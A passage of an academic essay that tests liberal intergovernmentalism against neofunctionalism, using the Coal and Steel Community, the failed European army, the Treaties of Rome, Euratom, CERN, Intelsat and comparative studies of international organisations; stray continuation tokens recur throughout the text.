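Economic interests mattered in all 15 decisions. In at least three, Moravcsik thought governments might have reached a different outcome without geopolitics or ideology. He also concluded that economic interests alone would have produced a free trade area covering most of Europe, with some common regulation and efforts to stabilise currencies. This is a considerable concession, because much of the dispute is about why the EEC became more than that.

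Moravcsik gave most weight to confidential records from the time, such as transcripts of cabinet meetings, and ignored later speculation. Helen Wallace, a political scientist who contributed to the symposium, thought he still relied too much on the recollections of national politicians, who have little reason to credit the Commission or to admit confusion. He replied that he had used memoirs and interviews mainly for facts, and preferred witnesses whose accounts other evidence supported. Historians can check how he used his sources because he explained how he ranked them, and some have disputed his reading of the evidence on de Gaulle.

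Wallace also thought the three stages were too tidy. She pointed out that Britain chose not to press the issue of its budget contribution when it negotiated entry, and that in 1974 it accepted a correction mechanism that did not solve the problem. Moravcsik's model can account for a government that bargains badly because it lacks information, but it has more difficulty with one that has the information and misjudges its own interests.

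In *Explaining the Treaty of Amsterdam*, Moravcsik and Nicolaïdis (1999) applied the model to a treaty later than the original five episodes. They followed British, French and German positions on 40 issues between April 1996 and May 1997. Of the 120 national positions, only six reversed. The positions also varied by subject, as the theory predicts. Germany, which received a disproportionate share of immigrants, pushed hardest for a common immigration policy, while Britain and Ireland, which had firmer control of their own borders, resisted it.

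Trade in services was an exception. French and British service firms were competitive and stood to gain from a common policy, but both governments opposed giving the Community sole authority because they distrusted the Commission as a negotiator. This agrees with Niemann and Schmitter's account of the same talks. The stability of the other positions is good evidence against the view that governments discover what they want during negotiations, but it doesn't show that forty years of earlier integration had left their preferences unchanged.

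### The choice of cases

Scharpf's main objection to Moravcsik's book was that its choice of cases made the conclusions unsurprising. Like Niemann and Schmitter, he thought a study confined to negotiations between governments was bound to find national preferences decisive. The negotiations were also about economic subjects, so economic concerns were likely to dominate. Since the decisions needed unanimous agreement, relative bargaining power was bound to matter.

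A researcher who studied only treaty negotiations would wrongly conclude that transport integration had failed. Governments deadlocked over opening up their transport markets in the 1960s, and France and Germany still opposed it in later treaty negotiations. Yet air, road and rail transport came under European competition law in the late 1980s and the 1990s, through what Scharpf describes as supranational processes.

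James Caporaso similarly argued in the symposium that functionalists look for gradual change in trade, travel and professional contacts, which has no single date and therefore never appears in a list of great decisions. He also noted that Moravcsik had not chosen cases that varied along any particular dimension, such as how controversial they were, so comparing them could reveal little about the conditions under which each explanation holds.

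Moravcsik replied in 1999 that he was explaining major bargains between governments and did not claim to have a complete theory of integration, because he thought such a theory was impossible. He saw no reason why gradual legal change should have the same causes as diplomacy. This is a fair answer to Scharpf, but it means the book could not show that neofunctionalists were wrong about what happens between treaties.

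By 2018 he was making the broader claim that liberal intergovernmentalism is the only genuine theory of integration among the current rivals, and that it covers everyday legislation as well as "grand bargains". His evidence is that ministers nearly always decide by consensus, and that formal voting rules do little to change the results that bargaining power would have produced. This applies the theory to more of the Council's work, but does not address the transport case, where much of the change happened outside the Council. To support the broader claim, he would need to show that the governments could have stopped such changes and chose not to.

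### Preferences that earlier integration has shaped

Moravcsik takes each government's preferences as given when a negotiation starts. Kleine and Pollack describe two later groups of critics who, like Haas, think earlier integration helps shape those preferences. Constructivists argue that European rules and norms change how governments define their interests. Historical institutionalists explain outcomes by the lasting and often unintended effects of earlier choices. They argue that firms and officials adapt to each agreement, which changes what governments later want or can do.

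In 2018 Moravcsik replied that his theory explains a decision by the constraints governments face at the time, whether those constraints came from earlier integration or from world markets. He accepted that feedback happens constantly, and that governments often intend it. They open their markets to increase exports, which creates more firms with an interest in open markets. De Gaulle himself said that the EEC would transform the French economy.

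Moravcsik also argues that the effects of earlier agreements have been too small to alter the long-term growth of trade and investment that drives preferences. He treats the euro as the main exception, because he doubts that many members would join again and yet none has left. In other cases, he says, governments have usually been able to adjust institutions that no longer suited them.

The first reply concedes more to the neofunctionalists than it seems to. If each agreement changes the preferences that governments bring to the next one, Moravcsik could explain every bargain correctly and Haas could still be right about why one bargain followed another. Paul Pierson, a leading historical institutionalist, accepted that intergovernmentalist claims are likely to hold "at any given point in time". Whether governments intended the feedback also doesn't matter much for the spread of integration,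 since the new exporters will lobby either way. The dispute therefore depends on Moravcsik's claim about size, which he supports with a brief assessment at the end of a book designed for another purpose.

### Whether other scholars adopted the theory

Moravcsik says liberal intergovernmentalism is a "baseline" because most researchers either confirm it or start from it. Jupille and Parsons checked this by examining the first thousand works Google Scholar listed as citing his 1993 article and the first thousand it listed as citing the 1998 book. They looked for works that applied all three stages to evidence.

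In these works and an earlier survey by the political scientist Daniel Naurin, Jupille and Parsons found four tests of the whole theory in which Moravcsik had no part, and none was favourable. One reached mostly negative conclusions. The other three, all by Parsons himself, rejected Moravcsik's account of preferences. More researchers had tested a single stage, usually bargaining, but none of them mainly confirmed the theory's account of it.

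Naurin surveyed research on the Council and also found few direct tests of the theory, but he interpreted this more favourably, concluding that most scholars accepted the theory implicitly. Both readings are possible, since researchers may not test what they take for granted, and testing all three stages on a single treaty can take years of archival work. The survey undermines Moravcsik's claim that other scholars have confirmed the theory, but it provides little evidence on whether the theory is true.

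Jupille and Parsons want to keep it in a narrower form. Researchers would derive preferences from trade interests, measure each government's outside option and how strongly it holds its preferences before looking at the result, and specify which commitment problems require which institutions. Based on Moravcsik's own account of what economic interests alone would have produced, they suspect this version would predict a free trade area with some monetary cooperation. The common agricultural policy, the regional funds and the euro would then need other explanations.

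## Coal and steel, the failed European army and the Treaties of Rome

### What the Schuman Plan pooled

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority, in an organisation that other European countries could join. Ownership of the mines and steelworks would not change. The governments would pool control of the market, including customs duties, freight rates and, for a time, prices and investment. They would appoint the Authority's members, but the members would be independent and their decisions would bind the governments. In the full text, reproduced in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*, Schuman called the plan "a first step in the federation of Europe" and said it would make war between France and Germany "materially impossible".

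The French government also had more immediate worries. Germany's share of Europe's steel production had fallen from 38 per cent in 1938 to 18 per cent in 1949, while the Allies still limited its output. French steelmakers needed coking coal from the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. But as Alter and Steinberg (2007) explain in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, by 1949 the United States clearly intended to free West Germany from most Allied supervision. A common authority would give France some say over German industry afterwards. The West German government wanted equal standing with its neighbours and an end to Allied controls, and the plan offered both.

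None of these motives came from earlier integration. Niemann and Schmitter accept that neofunctionalism cannot explain how integration starts, but the theory still has to explain what followed.

The treaty the six governments signed in 1951 was less ambitious than Schuman's proposal. The Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to control the High Authority, and Italy and Belgium won five years of protection for their industries. The High Authority still had unusual powers on paper. It could tax and fine firms, block mergers, and prohibit investments that depended on illegal subsidies. It could also set production quotas if the Council agreed that the industry was in "manifest crisis".

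### Haas's evidence from parties, unions and firms

Haas compared the positions of political parties, trade associations and trade unions in 1952, when the High Authority began work, and in 1957. He found that groups which had opposed or doubted the plan were working with it and organising across borders to influence it. Members of the common assembly sat in party groups instead of national delegations. The German Social Democrats, who had voted against the coal and steel treaty, voted for the EEC in 1957.

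Interviews with German coal and steel leaders support Haas's account of the unions more than his account of the firms. Kriesberg (1960), in *German Businessmen and Union Leaders and the Schuman Plan*, reported that by 1956–57 union leaders had become clearly more favourable to the Community. The High Authority had paid for miners' housing. Its studies showed that German workers lived less well than workers in most of the other member countries, a finding that helped the unions in wage talks. The unions had also gained a voice in international economic policy through the Community's Consultative Committee.

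Nearly all the businessmen said they supported the Community, but most were irritated by particular decisions of the High Authority, and many complained about its levies, forms and supervision. Many favoured further steps towards European union, as long as these did not create another institution with a powerful High Authority.

The people who took part most in the Community's committees viewed the Community most favourably. They may have joined the committees because they already liked the Community, but Kriesberg doubted that this was the whole explanation. National union leaders were more involved and more favourable than local ones, and the unions had not chosen them for their views on Europe. This is the kind of learning that Haas and Lindberg described, although the interviews cover only one country and rely partly on people's memories of their earlier hopes and fears.

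The Social Democrats' views may have changed less than their votes did. Shaev (2018), in *Liberalising Regional Trade*, traces their support for a common market to the First World War, when they concluded that protectionism leads to war. In about 1949, before Schuman announced his plan, they supported a customs union that included France and West Germany. One of their objections to the coal and steel treaty was that it integrated only parts of the economy. A party with these views could oppose the Coal and Steel Community and then support the EEC without having learned anything from the High Authority. Its views mattered because, by Shaev's calculation, neither the French nor the German parliament had a majority for the EEC without socialist votes.

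### How the High Authority used its powers

Alter and Steinberg describe the Coal and Steel Community as mainly a "paper tiger". The table compares its rules with what they and Kriesberg report about the 1950s.

| Field | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Firms had to publish their prices and could not discriminate between buyers | Many firms charged other prices, and the French government went on controlling domestic steel prices |
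| Cartels and mergers | Cartels were generally illegal, and mergers needed approval | The High Authority broke up GEORG, a German coal sales cartel, but German firms merged again and the French government arranged mergers of its own |
| Subsidies | Generally illegal, with temporary exceptions | France gave cheap loans, Germany gave tax credits, and Italy kept its exceptions beyond the agreed five years |
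| Transport | Railways had to publish their rates and charge the same whatever a firm's nationality | Governments removed openly discriminatory rules, but rail rates still favoured local producers |

Alter and Steinberg argue that even the opening of the common market for coal and iron ore in February 1953 was mainly symbolic, because no tariffs or quotas protected these markets at the time. Their claim may be slightly too strong, since Kriesberg found that the end of coal tariffs had helped mines around Aachen, near the Dutch and Belgian borders.

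In 1954 the High Authority admitted that firms broke its pricing rules more often than they kept them. It then let them depart from their published prices by up to 2.5 per cent, until the Court ruled this allowance illegal. Haas thought the allowance showed that the High Authority was flexible, while the economist William Diebold saw it as evidence that the High Authority could not enforce its rules. Diebold's reading is more convincing, because the High Authority changed the rule only after it had failed to stop firms from breaking it.

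The record on transport is awkward for the neofunctionalists' usual example of coal and freight. Schuman had promised in 1950 that discriminatory freight rates would not apply to coal and steel. The governments therefore foresaw the link, rather than discovering it later, and wrote a rule about it into the treaty. When railways continued to favour local producers, governments neither stopped them nor accepted a proposal for a wider transport community. They apparently did not value an open coal market enough to take either step.

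Alter and Steinberg attribute this to changes in the industry. France had feared a shortage of coking coal, but American coal became cheap and plentiful. Steelmakers sold mostly to customers in their own countries, so one government's subsidies did little visible harm to its neighbours. Governments wanted to protect jobs and build up national firms, so separate markets suited them. The High Authority also had no control over exchange rates or government loans to industry, which distorted trade more than many of the practices it could forbid.

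Firms did move some of their activity to the common institutions, a change that Lindberg's definition of integration covers. The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963. In one, Dutch coal producers challenged a bonus for German miners. The Court ruled the bonus illegal in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964. But many of the cases challenged the High Authority's decisions, so a firm that went to the Court did not necessarily want the common institutions to have more power.

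### The coal crisis of 1959

Between 1957 and 1958, unsold coal at the Community's mines rose from 7 million to 22 million tonnes. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* attributes the glut mainly to cheap American coal and competition from oil and gas. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis so that it could limit production and imports.

The Council rejected the High Authority's plan on 14 May 1959. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, reported for *Le Monde* that those three countries voted against it and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg for it. CVCE describes all six as opposed, but Laybourn was reporting from Strasbourg the next day and gives each country's vote. He adds that the plan could have passed if only one of the two big producers, France or Germany, had opposed it. The voting rule allowed the other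 members to overrule either country, but not both together.

The governments' objections were mostly about who would bear the cost. According to Time's *Western Europe Old Habits*, the German economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, preferred national duties on imported coal to production quotas. The French did not want to put their own miners out of work to help Belgian ones. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister who chaired the meeting, denied that the Council was taking away the High Authority's crisis powers. He said ministers had only refused to let it use them for a plan they considered too interventionist. If he was right, this was not spillback in the strict sense, but it showed that the High Authority could use its strongest power only when the large governments wanted it to.

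Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if the Council did nothing. In response, the ministers agreed to raise the funds for supplementary unemployment pay for Belgian miners from 2 million to 5 million dollars, and to allow subsidies to reduce the price of Belgian coal. The High Authority gained no new powers as a result.

Governments did declare a manifest crisis in 1981, this time in steel, after several years of expensive national rescues had failed. The Commission, which had replaced the High Authority, set quotas for about 80 per cent of steel products. Alter and Steinberg suggest that governments were more willing to grant these powers because they would lapse when the treaty expired in 2002. Many observers expected the intervention to lead to further integration, but governments refused to repeat it when steel went into recession again in the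 early 1990s. The Community spent most of its fifty years close to what Schmitter calls encapsulation, and the general European institutions absorbed what was left of its work.

### A European army and a political community

The same six governments had tried to create a common army, a much larger project than pooling coal and steel, while the High Authority was still being set up. After the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States wanted West German troops to help defend Western Europe. The French government did not want a German national army, so its prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European one. In May 1952 the six signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community. German soldiers would serve in multinational corps with a common budget and executive, and NATO's supreme commander would direct them in war. France could keep separate forces for its colonies.

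Under the treaty, the new community's assembly was also to plan a more permanent political structure. Foreign ministers gave this work to an enlarged version of the coal and steel assembly instead of waiting for the new assembly to meet. The enlarged assembly drafted a statute for a European Political Community in March 1953. This community would have had an elected parliamentary chamber, a senate and an executive, and would gradually have absorbed the coal and steel community and the defence community.

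Within three years, the six had gone from pooling coal to drafting something like a federal constitution. The pressure to do so came from the Korean War and the United States rather than from spillover, since the coal market could work without a common army.

On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to stop considering the defence treaty, without fully debating its contents. West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had already approved it. French Communists and Gaullists opposed it almost unanimously, and the Socialists and the centre parties split. Some deputies rejected German rearmament in any form, while others could not accept the loss of a purely French army. Many disliked facing Germany in a community that Britain had declined to join. Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953 had also made the Soviet threat seem less urgent. The prime minister,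 Pierre Mendès France, had failed to get the changes he wanted from the other governments, and he did not stake his government's survival on the vote.

The available alternatives explain this result better than Hoffmann's distinction between high and low politics, which seems to fit but doesn't account for the four parliaments that had been willing to pool their armies. West Germany could rearm within NATO instead, and it joined the alliance in May 1955 with an army of its own. French deputies had approved the agreements that allowed this, accepting the national German army that Pleven had wanted to prevent, while France kept control of its own forces. The political community had no such alternative and disappeared with the treaty to which governments had attached it.

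Starting with defence also removed several conditions that neofunctionalists rely on. A common army offered no regular gains to firms or unions that could then lobby for more. The French parties argued about it publicly for two years, so officials could not settle it privately. Each of the six parliaments had to agree to a transfer of power that people could easily understand, and the long delay gave opponents time to organise. A vote in 1952 might still have gone the other way, and one defeat does not prove that defence can never come first.

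In *60 Years ago*, the historian Wilfried Loth reports that the defeat demoralised supporters of integration in the other countries and left a widespread dislike of supranational institutions in France. Any new proposal had to take account of that.

### From Messina to Rome

Officials of the Coal and Steel Community responded by asking for it to cover more sectors. The High Authority's German vice-president, Franz Etzel, suggested adding transport and other forms of energy, because coal competed with other fuels and its price to the buyer depended on freight costs. The common assembly supported this in December 1954. Monnet had the most hope for atomic energy, and in April 1955 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the proposals to his counterparts.

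Here officials of the common institutions were using technical links between sectors to argue for a larger task, as neofunctionalists would expect. But the Dutch foreign minister, Jan Willem Beyen, objected that integrating single sectors imposed costs on the rest of the economy and would probably produce cartels. He proposed a customs union of the six that would develop into a full economic union.

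The Dutch already wanted a common market during the 1952–53 talks on the political community, when the High Authority had barely started work, so they did not get the idea from its success. A neofunctionalist could still say that the weaknesses of the coal and steel scheme strengthened Beyen's case for going further. That is a plausible form of spillover, but Haas expected groups to ask for more because they were satisfied with what they had.

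Neither the French nor the West German government was enthusiastic. French ministers liked the atomic plan but expected industry and unions to protest against a common market. Erhard thought that a six-country customs union would obstruct freer trade with the rest of the world. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments therefore combined the two plans, hoping that each would attract the government that disliked the other plan. When the six foreign ministers met at Messina in Sicily in June 1955, they agreed only to let a committee of experts study the possibilities.

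Spaak chaired the committee and gave the High Authority's representatives a continuous advisory role. Pierre Uri, the Coal and Steel Community's chief economist, was one of the two main authors of its report. In 1956 the report became the basis for treaty negotiations on a common market and on Euratom, the atomic energy community. The negotiations nearly failed over France's demand that its partners bring their working hours and social costs closer to French levels, and a foreign ministers' meeting in October broke down over the length of the working week. Britain had meanwhile proposed a wider free trade area for industrial goods, which Erhard and many German exporters preferred.

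Chancellor Konrad Adenauer overruled Erhard. He wanted to tie West Germany firmly to the West, and American plans to cut troop numbers in Europe had made him more interested in cooperating with France. On 6 November 1956 he was in Paris with the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, while the United States and the Soviet Union were forcing Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt. The two leaders' experts turned the French demand on social costs into a vague declaration, with safeguards for industries that suffered. Loth thinks the Suez crisis made the French more willing to accept European unity, but he also finds that Mollet's government had already agreed by July to sign both treaties at the same time.

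In the remaining bargains, France obtained a fund of 581 million dollars for overseas territories over five years, less than half of what it had first thought necessary. The governments agreed to include farming but left the details to a later conference. Mollet submitted the treaties to parliament at once, to avoid the kind of opposition that had built up against the European army. In July 1957 the National Assembly approved them by 342 to 239.

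The Coal and Steel Community therefore provided experienced negotiators, draft texts and legal procedures, but created little of the demand for a common market. The Benelux governments proposed the common market, but could not have secured it without France and West Germany. Commercial interests help to explain why the Dutch wanted a larger market and why France insisted on including farming, but not why West Germany chose a customs union of six over the British proposal. Moravcsik himself concluded that economic interests alone would have produced a free trade area, and Adenauer's intervention suggests that political motives led West Germany to choose the customs union.

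The result is also an odd example of spillover, because the scope of integration grew while its level fell. The EEC covered most of the economy, but its Commission had weaker means of enforcement than the High Authority. As Alter and Steinberg point out, the High Authority could withhold payments from a state that broke the rules, while the Commission could only take the state to the Court, which could declare that it had failed to meet its obligations. This was close to what many of Kriesberg's businessmen wanted, more integration without a second High Authority.

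### Milward's argument and the neofunctionalist reply

Alan Milward rejected the idea that integration had begun to replace the nation state. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), he argued that governments weakened by depression and war had regained their citizens' support after 1945 by promising jobs, welfare and secure farm incomes. They could not keep all these promises alone. Exporters, for example, needed foreign markets to stay open, and farmers needed protected outlets for their surpluses. Governments gave up limited powers where this helped them keep these promises, and this strengthened them.

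Belgian coal was one of Milward's main cases. Belgium's mines were expensive to run, but closing them quickly would have devastated mining districts. Community aid helped the government spread out the closures. The Council's decisions of May 1959 fit this account well, since ministers refused to let the High Authority manage the coal market and then approved money for Belgian miners. France's demands over farming, social costs and overseas territories also came from domestic commitments.

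Milward's argument explains why governments wanted binding cooperation better than it explains the form they chose. A wider free trade area would also have opened markets, and many German exporters would have welcomed it. His argument is also hard to refute if any benefit to a government counts as a rescue. To test it, historians have to show which promise a government could not have kept without the treaty.

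Niemann and Schmitter reply that Milward unfairly faults neofunctionalism for failing to explain the start of integration, which was never its main subject. They concede that the criticism is partly fair, because early neofunctionalists wanted a general theory. Their defence holds for the Schuman Plan but not for the EEC, which neofunctionalists present as a result of the coal and steel scheme. Niemann and Schmitter themselves write that coal and steel cooperation had "spilled over" into the EEC and Euratom.

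Haas's and Milward's accounts can be compatible. Haas did not expect the states to disappear, and a government that used the EEC to support its farmers could also give them a reason to take their demands to Brussels.

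## Technology organisations that stayed narrow

The six governments created two communities in Rome in March 1957, and Monnet had expected the atomic one to lead. He thought no European country could carry out an ambitious nuclear programme alone, and he saw little organised opposition to a joint one. According to Elli's *A politically-tinted rationality* (2006), Monnet recalled in his memoirs that an atomic pool modelled on the one for coal and steel had looked like an easy way to recover from the defeat of the plan for a European army. Coal output was falling and Europe was buying more and more oil from the Middle East. Many people regarded atomic energy as a miracle cure (CVCE, 1997).

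Euratom did not lead integration or build the European nuclear industry that its treaty promised. But an international body can do its job well and still stay narrow. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, which built the first global satellite network, both succeeded at their tasks without starting a political union.

### Euratom's powers

On paper, Euratom had more control over nuclear fuel than the High Authority had over coal. The treaty made the Community the legal owner of plutonium and enriched uranium in civil use, although whoever lawfully held the material could use it freely. A Supply Agency had first claim on uranium from the member states and the sole right to sign supply contracts. The Commission could send inspectors to check that nobody was diverting civil material to other purposes. According to a summary of the treaty, *Treaty establishing the European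 Atomic Energy Community (Euratom)*, Euratom's powers extend only to peaceful civil uses, so they did not cover weapons.

Euratom's position in research was weaker. It could run laboratories and pay for projects, but CVCE's *The causes of the failure* points out that the treaty did not pool national research, so countries duplicated one another's work. Euratom's Commission also depended on national contributions, whereas the High Authority could tax firms directly.

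### Why national programmes prevailed

The French government wanted a joint European plant to enrich uranium, and some French leaders hoped Euratom's support would help pay for research on an atomic bomb. The government also wanted some control over German nuclear development, which, with American help, might overtake France's. But it intended to keep its military and energy programmes independent.

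France's partners had no weapons programmes and cared more about cost. French reactors ran on natural uranium, which France had at home and in its colonies. American reactors needed enriched uranium, and the United States had cut its export price drastically. In November 1958 Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with Washington, and the partners bought American power stations and American fuel. The fuel came with strict controls and a ban on military use, so France could not use it for a bomb, but these restrictions did not hurt Italian or German power companies. In 1969 the French nuclear industry also gave up natural uranium because it had proved too expensive.

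Intergovernmentalists would have expected Euratom to stay narrow. Cheap American fuel gave every member except France a good alternative to a European enrichment plant, so they had little reason to pay for one. The German government also objected on free-market grounds to a public authority controlling the fuel supply. It refused to pay Euratom's prices, which were well above the world price, and so undermined the Supply Agency's monopoly.

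Britain had a better alternative to joining Euratom than any of the six, since it was ahead of them in nuclear engineering and had a large national programme. It stayed out, as bargaining theory would predict, but Elli's account does not suggest a careful calculation of advantage. Officials at the power ministry argued that the British lead would not last and that Britain should trade it for good terms while it could. The Atomic Energy Authority replied that even conditional membership would make its organisation "disintegrate under the added strain". Elli concludes that prestige and bureaucratic interests strongly influenced the decision. He also finds that the nuclear industry took no part in it, although coal and steel firms had been involved when Britain considered its relationship with the Coal and Steel Community.

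Euratom's officials were in no position to change the governments' minds. Étienne Hirsch, the French federalist who headed its Commission from 1959, thought it needed strong supranational powers, which de Gaulle opposed. Hirsch offended de Gaulle by approaching the United States on his own in 1961, and the governments did not renew his term in 1962. The officials also contradicted one another. Hirsch said there was no case for building nuclear power stations, while Eildert Stijkel, the director-general for industry, circulated promising estimates of demand. Stijkel had already suggested a joint programme of up to ten British reactors. Elli suspects that Stijkel may have been playing on British anxieties to give the Commission a larger role. If so, this was a failed attempt at cultivated spillover.

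The expected energy shortage did not arrive. Fossil fuels were already gaining the advantage by 1958, and fears about oil supplies faded. Governments then focused on "fair return", the principle that each should benefit in proportion to its contribution, and Euratom's Joint Research Centre was eventually divided among Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. *Rethinking Nuclear Integration*, a conference paper on Italy, France and the nuclear business, dates Euratom's crisis to 1965 and its stagnation to 1967–69. Afterwards Euratom dropped its industrial ambitions and concentrated on research, including nuclear fusion.

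Euratom fails Niemann's test for a strong functional link. Cheap oil made its original goal less urgent, and American fuel gave governments another way to reach it. Background conditions cannot explain the difference between Euratom and the EEC, because both had the same six members and began work on the same day. The comparison supports the revised neofunctionalists, who expect integration to spread from some sectors but not others, and counts against the view that a technology's importance is enough to bring about integration.

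Euratom remains a legally separate community run by the EU's institutions. The Commission inspects civil nuclear material, the Supply Agency still handles fuel contracts, and the Community sets radiation-protection standards and funds fusion research. Of these functions, bargaining theory best explains the inspections, because governments cannot easily see what their neighbours do with plutonium and have reason to want an independent check. The United States also insisted on controls over the fuel it sold, so the inspections did not arise only from mutual distrust among the six founding members.

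### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build research machines that most of them could not have built alone. Its convention restricts it to fundamental research, excludes military work and requires it to make its results public. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) gives it as an example of an organisation with a single policy.

CERN's work creates little obvious need for governments to integrate neighbouring policies. A particle accelerator works equally well whether or not the states that pay for it share a tariff or a currency. Its users are physicists, who lobby for better accelerators. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and the laboratory put the software in the public domain in 1993. The Web had enormous effects elsewhere, but CERN did not take on a new area of policy as a result.

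Bargaining theory explains CERN easily. Suppose an accelerator costs 100 and each of twelve governments values its share in it at 15. No government would build the accelerator alone, because doing so would lose it 85, but together they gain 12 × 15 − 100 = 80. Each government can see whether the others have paid and whether the machine works, so they have little need for a powerful common body to police hidden cheating. They can leave the physics to specialists and control the budget through CERN's Council, on which every member state sits.

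CERN's formal independence from governments has, if anything, declined. *Discovering cooperation* (Lenz, Ceka and colleagues, 2022) measured how much authority 41 regional organisations gave to independent bodies between 1950 and 2019. This authority fell over the whole period in only two of them, CERN and the Economic Community of Central African States.

CERN has extended its work within physics. In July 2006 its Council unanimously adopted a strategy for European particle physics as a whole, beyond the laboratory's own machines. The briefing book by Åkesson, Aleksan and colleagues (2006), *Towards the European Strategy for Particle Physics*, included scenarios for who should run particle physics in future, ranging from no change to the European Union taking the lead.

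### Intelsat

Intelsat is a more awkward case for neofunctionalists, because it sold a commercial service with obvious links to broadcasting, telephones and the space industry. In 1962 the United States set up a private company, Comsat, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded Intelsat under interim agreements, with Comsat as its manager. Members invested capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. They could expect contracts in proportion to their investment only if their firms' price and quality were competitive, a condition that Euratom's "fair return" did not have.

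Intelsat's voting rules gave the United States control without letting it act entirely alone (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic and long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. Including domestic calls increased the American share. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, however many states joined.

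Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5 per cent, so with their support the United States could wait 60 days and overrule all the Europeans. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because they all understood how the votes added up.

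The European governments accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. The United States had the money and technology to go ahead alone, but it wanted partners because a shared system would be a better propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and because other countries would have to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them. To get a quick agreement on favourable terms, it promised to renegotiate later.

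Talks on Intelsat's permanent agreements began in 1969, the year it achieved global coverage, and the agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent regardless of use, and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also included a procedure for members to set up separate systems. Intelsat gained authority over its existing task, which is closer to what Schmitter called build-up than to spillover. When the Americans signed the interim agreements, they already expected the permanent terms to be less favourable. This fits the intergovernmentalist view that governments foresee the main consequences of their agreements.

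Neofunctionalists would expect members with unmet needs to ask the common body to do more, but Intelsat's members could meet those needs elsewhere. They built domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. This is spill-around, which the 1973 agreements had made easier. Intelsat was also open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, so its members shared little beyond an interest in transmitting telephone calls and television.

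Fibre-optic cables took over much of Intelsat's telephone business in the 1990s. Competition forced it to lower prices in rich countries, and its rules against price discrimination extended the reductions to poorer ones, where it could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War the United States also had less political use for it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The habits and investments that neofunctionalists expect to protect a common body do so only while it is hard to replace. Intelsat's customers had relied on it for decades, but they had little reason to defend the intergovernmental organisation once they could buy the same service elsewhere.

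### Comparisons with other organisations

Early neofunctionalists wanted their theory to apply outside Europe too, and in 1964 Haas and Schmitter used it to assess the prospects for unity in Latin America. They compared economic unions on nine conditions. Some were about the members before they joined, such as their relative size, their trade with one another and the similarity of their elites. Others were about what governments intended when they signed and how much power they gave the common institutions. The rest covered how the union worked afterwards, including how well governments adapted in a crisis.

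Haas and Schmitter sensibly compared regions to get beyond a single case, but they still took much of their idea of success from western Europe. A list of features drawn from one success may include some that had nothing to do with it, and other regions will then appear to lack something essential. The members' background also cannot explain why CERN and Euratom stayed narrow, because their founders were largely the same countries that went on to integrate most.

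Hooghe and colleagues studied far more cases, following 76 international organisations year by year from 1950 to 2010. They used founding documents to classify each organisation as task-specific, with a purpose that its members specified fairly completely in advance, or general-purpose, with an open-ended purpose such as the EU's "ever closer union". They separately counted how many of 25 policy areas each organisation handled, using eight kinds of legal, financial and organisational evidence.

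| | Task-specific | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 44 | 32 |
| Average new members per year | 1.30 | 0.31 |
| Average new policy areas per year | 0.022 | 0.185 |
| Policy areas added between founding and 2010 | About 1 | 6.2 |

At these rates, a task-specific organisation would add a policy area about every 45 years and a general-purpose one about every five. Narrow bodies mostly grew by admitting more states, but they were not necessarily weak. Hooghe and Marks (2014), who studied 72 organisations as they stood in 2010, note that general-purpose bodies tend to delegate more and task-specific ones to pool more. States seem more willing to risk being outvoted when they know what the votes will be about.

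Lenz and colleagues treat open-ended founding contracts as the starting condition that neofunctionalists had failed to specify. They argue that links between policies create pressure to expand in every organisation, but that officials and governments can respond more easily when the contract leaves the purpose open. An intergovernmentalist can read the same figures as showing that governments get what they wanted, since those that want broad cooperation write open-ended treaties and those that want a laboratory write narrow ones. Hooghe and colleagues themselves assume that governments anticipate the effects of the contracts they choose. The data therefore show that organisations founded for a narrow purpose tend to stay narrow, but not how far the wording of the contract itself limits their expansion.

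Members sometimes rewrite a narrow contract. Of the 41 regional organisations that Lenz and colleagues studied, 16 began with closed-ended contracts, and only three of those (Benelux, the Caribbean Community and the Intergovernmental Authority on Development in eastern Africa) later adopted open-ended ones. Members of the African organisation had created it in 1986 to coordinate relief from drought and famine.

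Formal mandates may also understate what organisations do from day to day. Liu (2026), in *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations*, collected 630,500 job advertisements from 234 organisations between 2007 and 2024 to see what work they were hiring for. Organisations without an original mandate for climate change or artificial intelligence moved into these subjects, but only when their most important member state had made the subject a priority. After Donald Trump won the American election in 2016, organisations dominated by the United States paid less attention to climate. Liu's interviews suggest that senior officials usually started the new work without being told to. These officials resemble the ones Haas described, but they expanded into areas where a powerful government already wanted more done, and retreated when it lost interest.

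### The danger of generalising from the European Union

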